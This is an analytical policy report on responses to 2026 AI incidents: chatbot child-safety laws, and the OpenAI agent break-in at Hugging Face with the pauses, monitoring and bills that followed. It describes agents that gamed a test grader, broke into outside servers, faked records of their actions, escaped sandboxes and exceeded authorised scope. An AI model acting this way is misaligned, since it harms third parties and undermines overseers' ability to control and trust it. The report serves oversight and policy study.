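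The committee weakened the bill before advancing it. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that an amendment limited age checks to companion chatbots, narrowed the crime involving sexual conversations and dropped the requirement for a reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human. The amendment also raised the maximum fine to $250,000 per offence. According to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought the new version was narrower but still threatened privacy and left it unclear which chatbots were covered.

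The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill. Ted Cruz voted for it in committee but had introduced a competing bill that relies on parent-managed accounts. In August the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, approved a child safety package with "family accounts" for chatbots (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*).

### What social media bills suggest would have happened anyway

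Legislators were restricting technology for children well before the public had heard of Sewell Setzer. In June 2024, New York passed its SAFE for Kids Act, which limits personalised feeds and night-time notifications for minors. California passed a similar law that September. Parents had also spent years blaming social media for their children's suicides, and their campaigns would probably have moved on to chatbots once most teenagers were using them.

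The social media laws explain much of the chatbot laws' content. New York's 2026 law takes its approach to age checks from the SAFE for Kids Act. California's parental controls and limits on notifications also resemble rules for social media. Newsom signed Adam's Law on the same day as a law banning autoplay and personalised feeds for users under 16. Some limits on children's use of chatbots would therefore very likely have come without these deaths, though perhaps a few years later.

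But SB 243 and New York's 2025 law mainly set out what a company must do when a user writes about suicide, which laws on addictive feeds do not cover. New York's ban on encouraging secrecy or discouraging children from seeking help closely follows the Raines' allegations. These clauses show most clearly how the deaths influenced the law.

The federal record gives less reason to expect that deaths will lead to legislation. Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on social media, in 2022. Bereaved parents campaigned for it, and the Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but it never became law. In June 2026 the House passed a package of child safety bills, and PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) described the differences with the Senate as an obstacle. On 30 September a single senator, Rand Paul,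 blocked an attempt to pass the Senate version without a vote, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*. The GUARD Act has much the same supporters as the Kids Online Safety Act and faces much the same objections about privacy and free speech, so its unanimous committee vote is weak evidence that it will pass.

### Ratings

| Event | What followed | Rating | Confidence |
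|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian man's death | Chai's crisis message | Triggered | Moderate |
| Setzer lawsuit | Character.AI's first crisis messages | Triggered | Fairly high |
| Setzer and other lawsuits | Character.AI's end to open-ended chat for minors | Triggered | Fairly high |
| Raine lawsuit | OpenAI's parental controls | Accelerated | Moderate |
| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI's looser criteria for telling the police | Triggered | Moderate; a narrower rule already existed |
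| Setzer lawsuit | California's SB 243 | Triggered | Moderate; some law on chatbots and children was likely in time |
| Setzer lawsuit | New York's law of 2025 | Accelerated | Low; interest in chatbot rules predated the lawsuit |
| Raine lawsuit | California's SB 1119 | Accelerated | Fairly high; AB 1064 was the forerunner |
| Raine lawsuit | New York's law of 2026 | Accelerated | Moderate; the clauses on secrecy and seeking help may be "triggered" |
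| Setzer and Raine lawsuits | GUARD Act, not enacted | Triggered | Moderate |
| Several deaths | Suits by eight states under older laws | Accelerated | Low; the complaints cite many other harms |

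## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, and what companies changed

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Nobody had told these agents to attack another company.

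OpenAI stopped parts of its training twice in the next three months, and Anthropic stopped some of its own. In early August, less than a month after the attack, OpenAI's tests suggested that its next model, Astra, was dangerously good at hacking. Some of the changes that summer followed from those tests and would probably have happened without the attack.

### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the agents in isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from each other.

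Two OpenAI models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI was already selling a version of it with more safeguards. The other was a research model of similar size that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist with hard problems and to work with other agents, and attributes most of the attack to it in its technical report on the incident.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved any of 198 tasks, which made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The research model's training had made matters worse because it sometimes rewarded the model for completing broken tasks improperly. According to OpenAI's records, the model probed its surroundings more and more often over one training run.

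### How many agents took part and what they were after

The best independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that studies what AI agents can do. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

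OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. The agents divided up the work, with one giving out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others.

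METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's grader worked, so that they could fool it. In late July, Fortune (2026) had reported that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. METR disagreed because the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that the grader would check how they got each flag and reject any they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

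OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, although it also discusses the agents' attempts to satisfy the grader. METR's explanation is probably better because it accounts for why agents that already had the flag kept going. On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and neither report found that they meant to harm Hugging Face.

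Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but joined it anyway. One hesitated to run unauthorised code but did so after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. METR also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. All the fakes it saw were small tests, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated grader rather than people, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more convincing fakes.

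METR's independence had limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says the report omits nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also admits that, while drafting the report, it considered whether publication might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes, so the evidence that the fixes work comes mostly from OpenAI.

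### The harm to Hugging Face and others

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They downloaded four private code repositories, took passwords and keys for other internal services, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

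Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The agents had also used other companies' services during the attack, and a separate group had taken control of part of OpenAI's own research systems by 19 July.

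Nobody was physically hurt, and the known damage was small for an intrusion of this size. OpenAI still called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, an unusually direct admission of failure from a company. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents could coordinate a real intrusion over several days without human direction, whereas Sydney had only made threats, which people could reasonably doubt meant anything.

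### Other agent incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. One model, Mythos 5, had made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its old test runs.

Next, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found 19 instances in which Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol had attempted attacks, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Meta also disclosed that a model had accessed outside organisations during an evaluation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Later cases concerned Google, Australia's Medicare portal and, at Anthropic, visa applications and a false tip about a homicide.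 A model can do harm by sending a false tip without hacking anything, so a test of hacking ability might not reveal this risk.

Smaller failures were already common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. In a post that July, OpenAI described one of its own cases. It had told a model to post its results only to Slack, an internal chat service, but the model also submitted them to a public project on GitHub. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Hugging Face attack therefore stood out more for its size and identifiable victim than for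 the behaviour involved.

### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI's first measures were clearly a response to the attack. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut its research environments' internet access. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it.

The cause of the training pause is less obvious, because OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and signs that Astra might have "Critical" hacking abilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks) on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. OpenAI stressed in its policy newsletter that it had not paused all research, training or products.

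OpenAI has been inconsistent about how much the Hugging Face attack influenced its safety changes. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. In a later post, OpenAI cited the training pause as an example of how, after the incident, it had acted on its commitment to slow down when it could not make a system safe enough.

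The dates fit the later version better. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August, so it had probably begun by 4 August. The company concluded only on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Astra's first test results may have come in a few days earlier, but OpenAI had known about the attack for two weeks by then.

OpenAI's earlier behaviour also suggests that it paused because the agents had broken into another company, since similar agent behaviour had led only to repairs when no other company was affected. Staff had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. After an alert on 27 June, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and decided that they did not need to stop the test. After finding in early July that agents had taken over an internal service, they repaired it and resumed the tests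 on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

### New monitoring and training

Several of OpenAI's lasting changes closely match the failures in July. OpenAI was already monitoring many models' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, but not in the tests that led to the attack. It now requires monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. The monitoring system is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting dangerous activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

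OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from the attack, which made the same attack easier to detect. Models could also learn to hide their intentions from the monitors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had designed its training to reduce this risk.

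OpenAI is also training agents to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. It seems very unlikely that the company would have given the second lesson such priority without the message board. But OpenAI says that many of its alignment methods, which are meant to make models behave as intended, were in development well before the incident. The attack probably made these changes happen sooner and determined some of their content.

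### What Astra's test results changed

Astra's rating comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework of December 2023. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown, which makes this a clear case of a company's safety policy working as intended.

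OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI would therefore initially give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. The rating explains this restriction better than the July attack, to which Fortune (2026) linked it. OpenAI had also strengthened its safeguards without a comparable incident in February, when it released the first model it treated as having "High" cyber capability.

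The framework had not prevented the Hugging Face attack, however. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, not Critical, and had never planned to release the research model. OpenAI has since said it will revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

The attack influenced how OpenAI tested Astra. The company used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a simulation in which a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. But the UK AI Security Institute later reported that, in its own simulation, an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests measured different behaviour, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but OpenAI's result is only weak evidence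 that Astra would stay within its limits elsewhere.

### The September pause and the cancelled release

OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it stopped training, testing and internal use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began on 20 September, the date that press reports at the time gave for the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably a mistake.

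During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, though OpenAI said it found no easy way for them to do so without its monitors noticing. It fixed the weaknesses and now trains its most advanced models without internet access. OpenAI had let the tests continue after the alert in June, but in September it stopped far more work over a brief, contained escape, which suggests that it had become much more cautious.

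On 22 October, outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Like Astra's rating, this decision was based on tests rather than an incident. But the agents in July had also failed to stay within scope, and the same test results might have worried OpenAI less a year earlier.

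Its proposal on safety cases is a different kind of response. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other dangerous industries have used them for decades. The September pause had immediate consequences, but a safety case has little effect unless a company is prepared to stop when the argument fails.

### Anthropic's pause and the embedded evaluators

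At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It described these steps as part of an effort to improve alignment and security. Its models had breached the three organisations during tests, so the halt to evaluations looks like a response to those incidents. In February, Anthropic had dropped its formal pledge to pause, so that pledge does not explain the summer pause.

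On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies had a recent example in METR's six days at OpenAI, and in July METR had called for independent investigators to have broad access after serious incidents. AI companies had already been letting outsiders test their models for years. The value of the pledges will depend on whether the evaluators can choose what to examine and publish their findings without a company's approval, which METR could not do in its investigation.

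Most of OpenAI's pauses have ended:

| What stopped | Reason given | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training and use of the research model behind the attack | The attack | No announced restart |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models for release | The attack and Astra's test results | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The same | Restarted on 28 August |
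| Some of OpenAI's smaller experimental runs | Stronger safeguards | Still on hold on 1 September |
| OpenAI's frontier training and internal use with tools | The September escape | Restarted on 1 October |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Better alignment and security | Paused for several weeks |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations | The same | Unclear |

### Whether the companies were serving their own interests

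Some critics suspect that these announcements were partly marketing, since a company that says its model can break into well-protected systems is also advertising how powerful the model is. Constellation Research asked in a headline whether Anthropic's disclosure was a "real worry or marketing". OpenAI and Anthropic also had reason to show lawmakers that they could restrain themselves. eWeek raised a different concern, that expensive safeguards could make it harder for smaller companies to compete.

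The costs were hard to verify. Experts told Forlini that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company of its size. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's activity adds about 20% to the computing that activity needs. This is a more serious expense because it continues for as long as the monitoring does. The company also says the safeguards delayed its research at "great cost", but it has not given a total.

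A marketing motive explains the disclosures better than it explains the pauses. OpenAI could have advertised Astra's abilities without stopping any training, and cancelling a release is an expensive way to promote a model. It also did not benefit from publishing the warnings its staff had missed. However, Hugging Face had already made the attack public and gone to the police, so OpenAI could not count on keeping its part secret. The pauses were also short, and Astra began to reach customers on 3 September, less than a month after OpenAI slowed its development.

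The companies probably acted from both concern and self-interest. They accepted delays of days or weeks and some lasting burdens, but they still decided when to stop and what counted as safe enough to continue. The strongest evidence of a real sacrifice is that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned product, while its competitors were still releasing theirs.

### Ratings

| Event | What followed | Rating | Confidence |
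|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Shutdown of the research model | Triggered | High |
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's two-week training pause | Triggered | Moderate; Astra's results were a second reason |
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's wider monitoring and new alignment training | Accelerated | Fairly high; much of the work had already begun |
| Hugging Face attack | Restrictions on Astra's development and release | Independent | Fairly high; the 2023 framework called for them |
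| September escape | OpenAI's second pause and training without internet access | Triggered | High |
| Agent incidents | Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Independent | Low; the incidents may have made OpenAI stricter |
| Breaches by Anthropic's models | Anthropic's halt to evaluations and riskier training | Triggered | Moderate |
| Agent incidents | Pledges on embedded evaluators | Accelerated | Moderate; outside testing already existed |

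## What governments did about the 2026 agent incidents

By early December 2026, almost five months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Congress had passed no law in response. Members had written several bills, and the White House had obtained a voluntary agreement from AI companies and set up a task force. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

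Work on two of the bills began before OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible for the attack, although their timing makes them look like quick responses. Their sponsors introduced them on 23 July, but the text of one dates from before the attack became public, and the other grew out of a draft from early June.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a House bill by Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. A company would have to comply if it offered such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

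The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules for these companies. Each would have to be able to stop its system, cut off users and shut the system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
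- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from those monitoring it
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

After such an incident, the department could order the company to slow or shut down the system, but it first had to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to a federal appeals court, but the request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

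The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is time-stamped 1:07 p.m. on 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so news of the attack cannot have prompted the bill. The news also seems to have changed little or nothing in it, because the thresholds in that copy match those in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), published the day Lieu introduced the bill.

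A better explanation is an episode in June, when the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time and had to suspend access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

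In the press release *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Lieu's office complained that the department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut the models down. A law that gives the government an explicit shutdown power, with an appeals procedure, would address that problem directly. Lieu's office also claims that the bill deals with the Hugging Face attack, which is much more doubtful.

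### The exception for tests

The Kill Switch Act covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the Hugging Face attack might not count because it began inside a test of hacking ability.

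The government could reply that breaking into another company's servers is not part of a controlled test, even if the agents started in one, and that is probably the more natural reading. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing fines of millions of dollars a day would have good reason to dispute that reading in court. The department could not settle the question itself, because the bill lets it update the definitions of a covered company and a covered system, but not of a covered incident.

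The bill also targets systems that companies offer to others, but OpenAI blamed most of the attack on a research model it never meant to release.

Even without these gaps, a kill switch would hardly have helped in July. OpenAI could already shut its agents down, but it did not know what they were doing to Hugging Face until the attack was over. The reporting duty would have added little, since the bill would have allowed 15 days and OpenAI told the public one day after linking its agents to the attack. The Act would be more useful against a company that, unlike OpenAI, refused to shut down a dangerous system.

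### Moran's reporting bill

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Moran had introduced in June, fits the attack much better. It would require developers of the riskiest models to tell the Commerce Department within seven days if a model tried to evade human oversight, get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access to other systems. They would also have to report near misses in which only luck had prevented serious harm.

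This bill's exception for tests is narrower. It covers behaviour only if a test designed to elicit that behaviour is the sole cause, customers are not using the model, and the behaviour does not suggest that the model would act similarly in use. OpenAI's test was not designed to make agents attack other companies, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack.

The bill would also encourage candour by preventing the government from using a report to regulate or punish the company that sent it. The government could still act on evidence it obtained in other ways. A company that failed to report could be fined up to $2 million a day.

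Moran introduced the bill on 25 June, more than two weeks before the attack. His announcement, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, argued that the country had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong". The attack was therefore an example of a problem he had already described and tried to fix.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the broadest of the House bills, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They had released a much longer draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, for expert and public comment (Rozen, *US House lawmakers release draft bill to regulate AI*, 4 June 2026).

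The duties in the FRONTIER Act increase with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit |
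| Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety measures continuously |

"Loss of control" of a model counts as a critical safety incident under the Act, even during a test and even if no one is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, concludes that the Act would require a report within three days whenever a model breaks out of its test environment. The bill does not define "loss of control", and the institute still wanted the sponsors to say explicitly that such breakouts count.

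Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act would clearly let the government stop a model that a company used only internally. But a risk would count as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The government would have struggled to show this for the July attack.

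According to the Canary Institute's analysis, the sponsors had added the shutdown power since June and cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours. The attack probably did not prompt the shutdown power, which already appears in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) on Trahan's website. The summary's filename includes the date 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, and congressional staff are unlikely to have designed a new federal power in the five days since Hugging Face's announcement. The summary does not give the deadline for incident reports, so the sponsors could have shortened it at the last minute.

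In the announcement *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), only one of the bill's six sponsors, Erin Houchin of Indiana, mentioned that an AI system had just escaped its developer's test environment. The others wrote about competition, fast-moving technology and the need for one national standard.

That national standard is the most disputed part of the bill. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Its targets, according to the summary, are the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without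 Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

### Investigations and Senate bills

In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the attack, as Axios reported. He held a hearing on 30 September and invited Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday.

Hawley planned a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who set an agent to commit crimes. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that this might be necessary because hacking laws often require proof of intent, which prosecutors would struggle to show when a company's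 agents did something the company never asked for. Ohm thought that state injury law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices could already cover some cases.

The attack probably explains the focus on hacking, but Hawley was already interested in liability. In 2025 he co-sponsored a bill that would let people sue over defective AI products. He and Richard Blumenthal also introduced a bill that year to make the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control. In September 2026 they used the agent incidents to press for a vote on the testing bill.

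The Federal Trade Commission enforces the ban that Ohm mentioned. On the day of the hearing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. If so, the disclosure did not trigger the investigation, though it may have given investigators much more to ask about.

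### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump opposed new rules throughout the autumn. In mid-September he called fears about AI a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could "self-police", as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported. Johnson also said he and Trump were summoning the industry's leaders to the White House.

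At the meeting on 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord. It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and recommends several layers of internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty. At Hawley's hearing the next day, Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, said Congress had to make sure such commitments were "not just empty declarations".

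The incidents probably helped bring about the accord, but the timing suggests that warnings from employees of AI companies were a more immediate cause. Johnson announced the meeting about a week after the employees started saying publicly that the technology could wipe out humanity, and almost two months after OpenAI admitted to the attack. Companies had also made voluntary safety promises at the White House in 2023 without an incident prompting them.

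On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, named after his administration's new term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to send Trump recommendations. Clayton has sounded much stricter than the accord. In a television interview on 17 October, he said Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, according to MeriTalk (2026).

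Clayton called incident reporting a central priority, and the force was considering making it mandatory. His example was an Anthropic test in which agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August. He said the government immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a repeat. Officials can get a company to cooperate once they know about an incident, but the force had not yet set a deadline for reports or a penalty for failing to report.

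### Ten practices for training and tests

The most specific federal response came on 16 October, when the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents. According to The Vanguard USA, the document is aimed at organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, so it applies to the situation that the Kill Switch Act leaves unclear.

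The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set. The practices include:

- giving agents access only to the systems they need, and only to approved network addresses
- placing decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area
- testing the controls and the monitoring by attacking them
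- shutting agents down after unintended activity or a failure of the monitoring
- starting or resuming a training run or test only if senior leaders accept the risk

Several of these closely match what went wrong at OpenAI. The document also asks companies to tell the government about control incidents and near misses and, where appropriate, to share details with the public as early as they can. Companies may refuse, except where they have existing legal duties, such as reporting some cybersecurity incidents to CISA.

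NIST said the practices were a step towards carrying out a recommendation in the White House's 2025 AI plan, and based them on its existing advice for handling security incidents. Some guidance was therefore likely even without the summer's incidents, but the incidents probably led the agencies to publish it sooner and focus on tests.

### California

On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI laws by 16 November. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* lists his requests: outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of their safety frameworks, a kill switch, and a requirement to report more kinds of incidents. Outside audits and a kill switch were part of SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024.

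The request about incident reports follows most directly from the summer's events. Under SB 53, the law Newsom signed in 2025, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. California might therefore have no clear right to a report if agents broke into dozens of a company's servers. Newsom wanted the law to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the recent hacks.

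Newsom also signed two laws in 2026 that set standards for outside AI auditors and require the state to register them, but neither requires an AI company to hire one. California legislators normally have to introduce bills by February, so work on these laws probably began well before the attack.

Newsom issued the order two months after OpenAI's admission and about ten days after the employees' warnings. CalMatters presents it mainly as a response to the incidents, but the warnings and his likely run for president in 2028 may also have influenced him. The incidents gave him a reason to change his mind about parts of SB 1047, and the warnings made that change politically easier. The legislature would have to pass any recommendation before it could bind a company, and Newsom suggested that he might call a special session.

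### Other countries

Some foreign governments were at least as worried about American control over AI as about the agents. The June export controls had cut off Anthropic's users around the world. Politico cited a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to counter talk of a US "kill switch". Lieu introduced a bill with that name the next day.

After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The two countries had already held talks on AI risks in Geneva in 2024, so the 2026 incidents may have influenced what the channel covers more than the decision to talk.

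The EU had less need for a new law because the AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents, though it is unclear whether the attack did enough harm to count as one. In the UK, the government's AI update of 7 September listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, a parliamentary committee on human rights called for a general AI law.

### The attack, the employees' warnings and the elections

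The Kill Switch Act gained almost no support in the weeks after the attack. PolicyRisk's *HR9917*, a page on a bill-tracking site, shows Moran as the only cosponsor until 15 September, when two more members joined. At least eight others followed in early October. The summer recess cannot fully explain the slow start, because PolicyRisk's *HR9477* shows that two Democrats signed on to Moran's reporting bill in late August.

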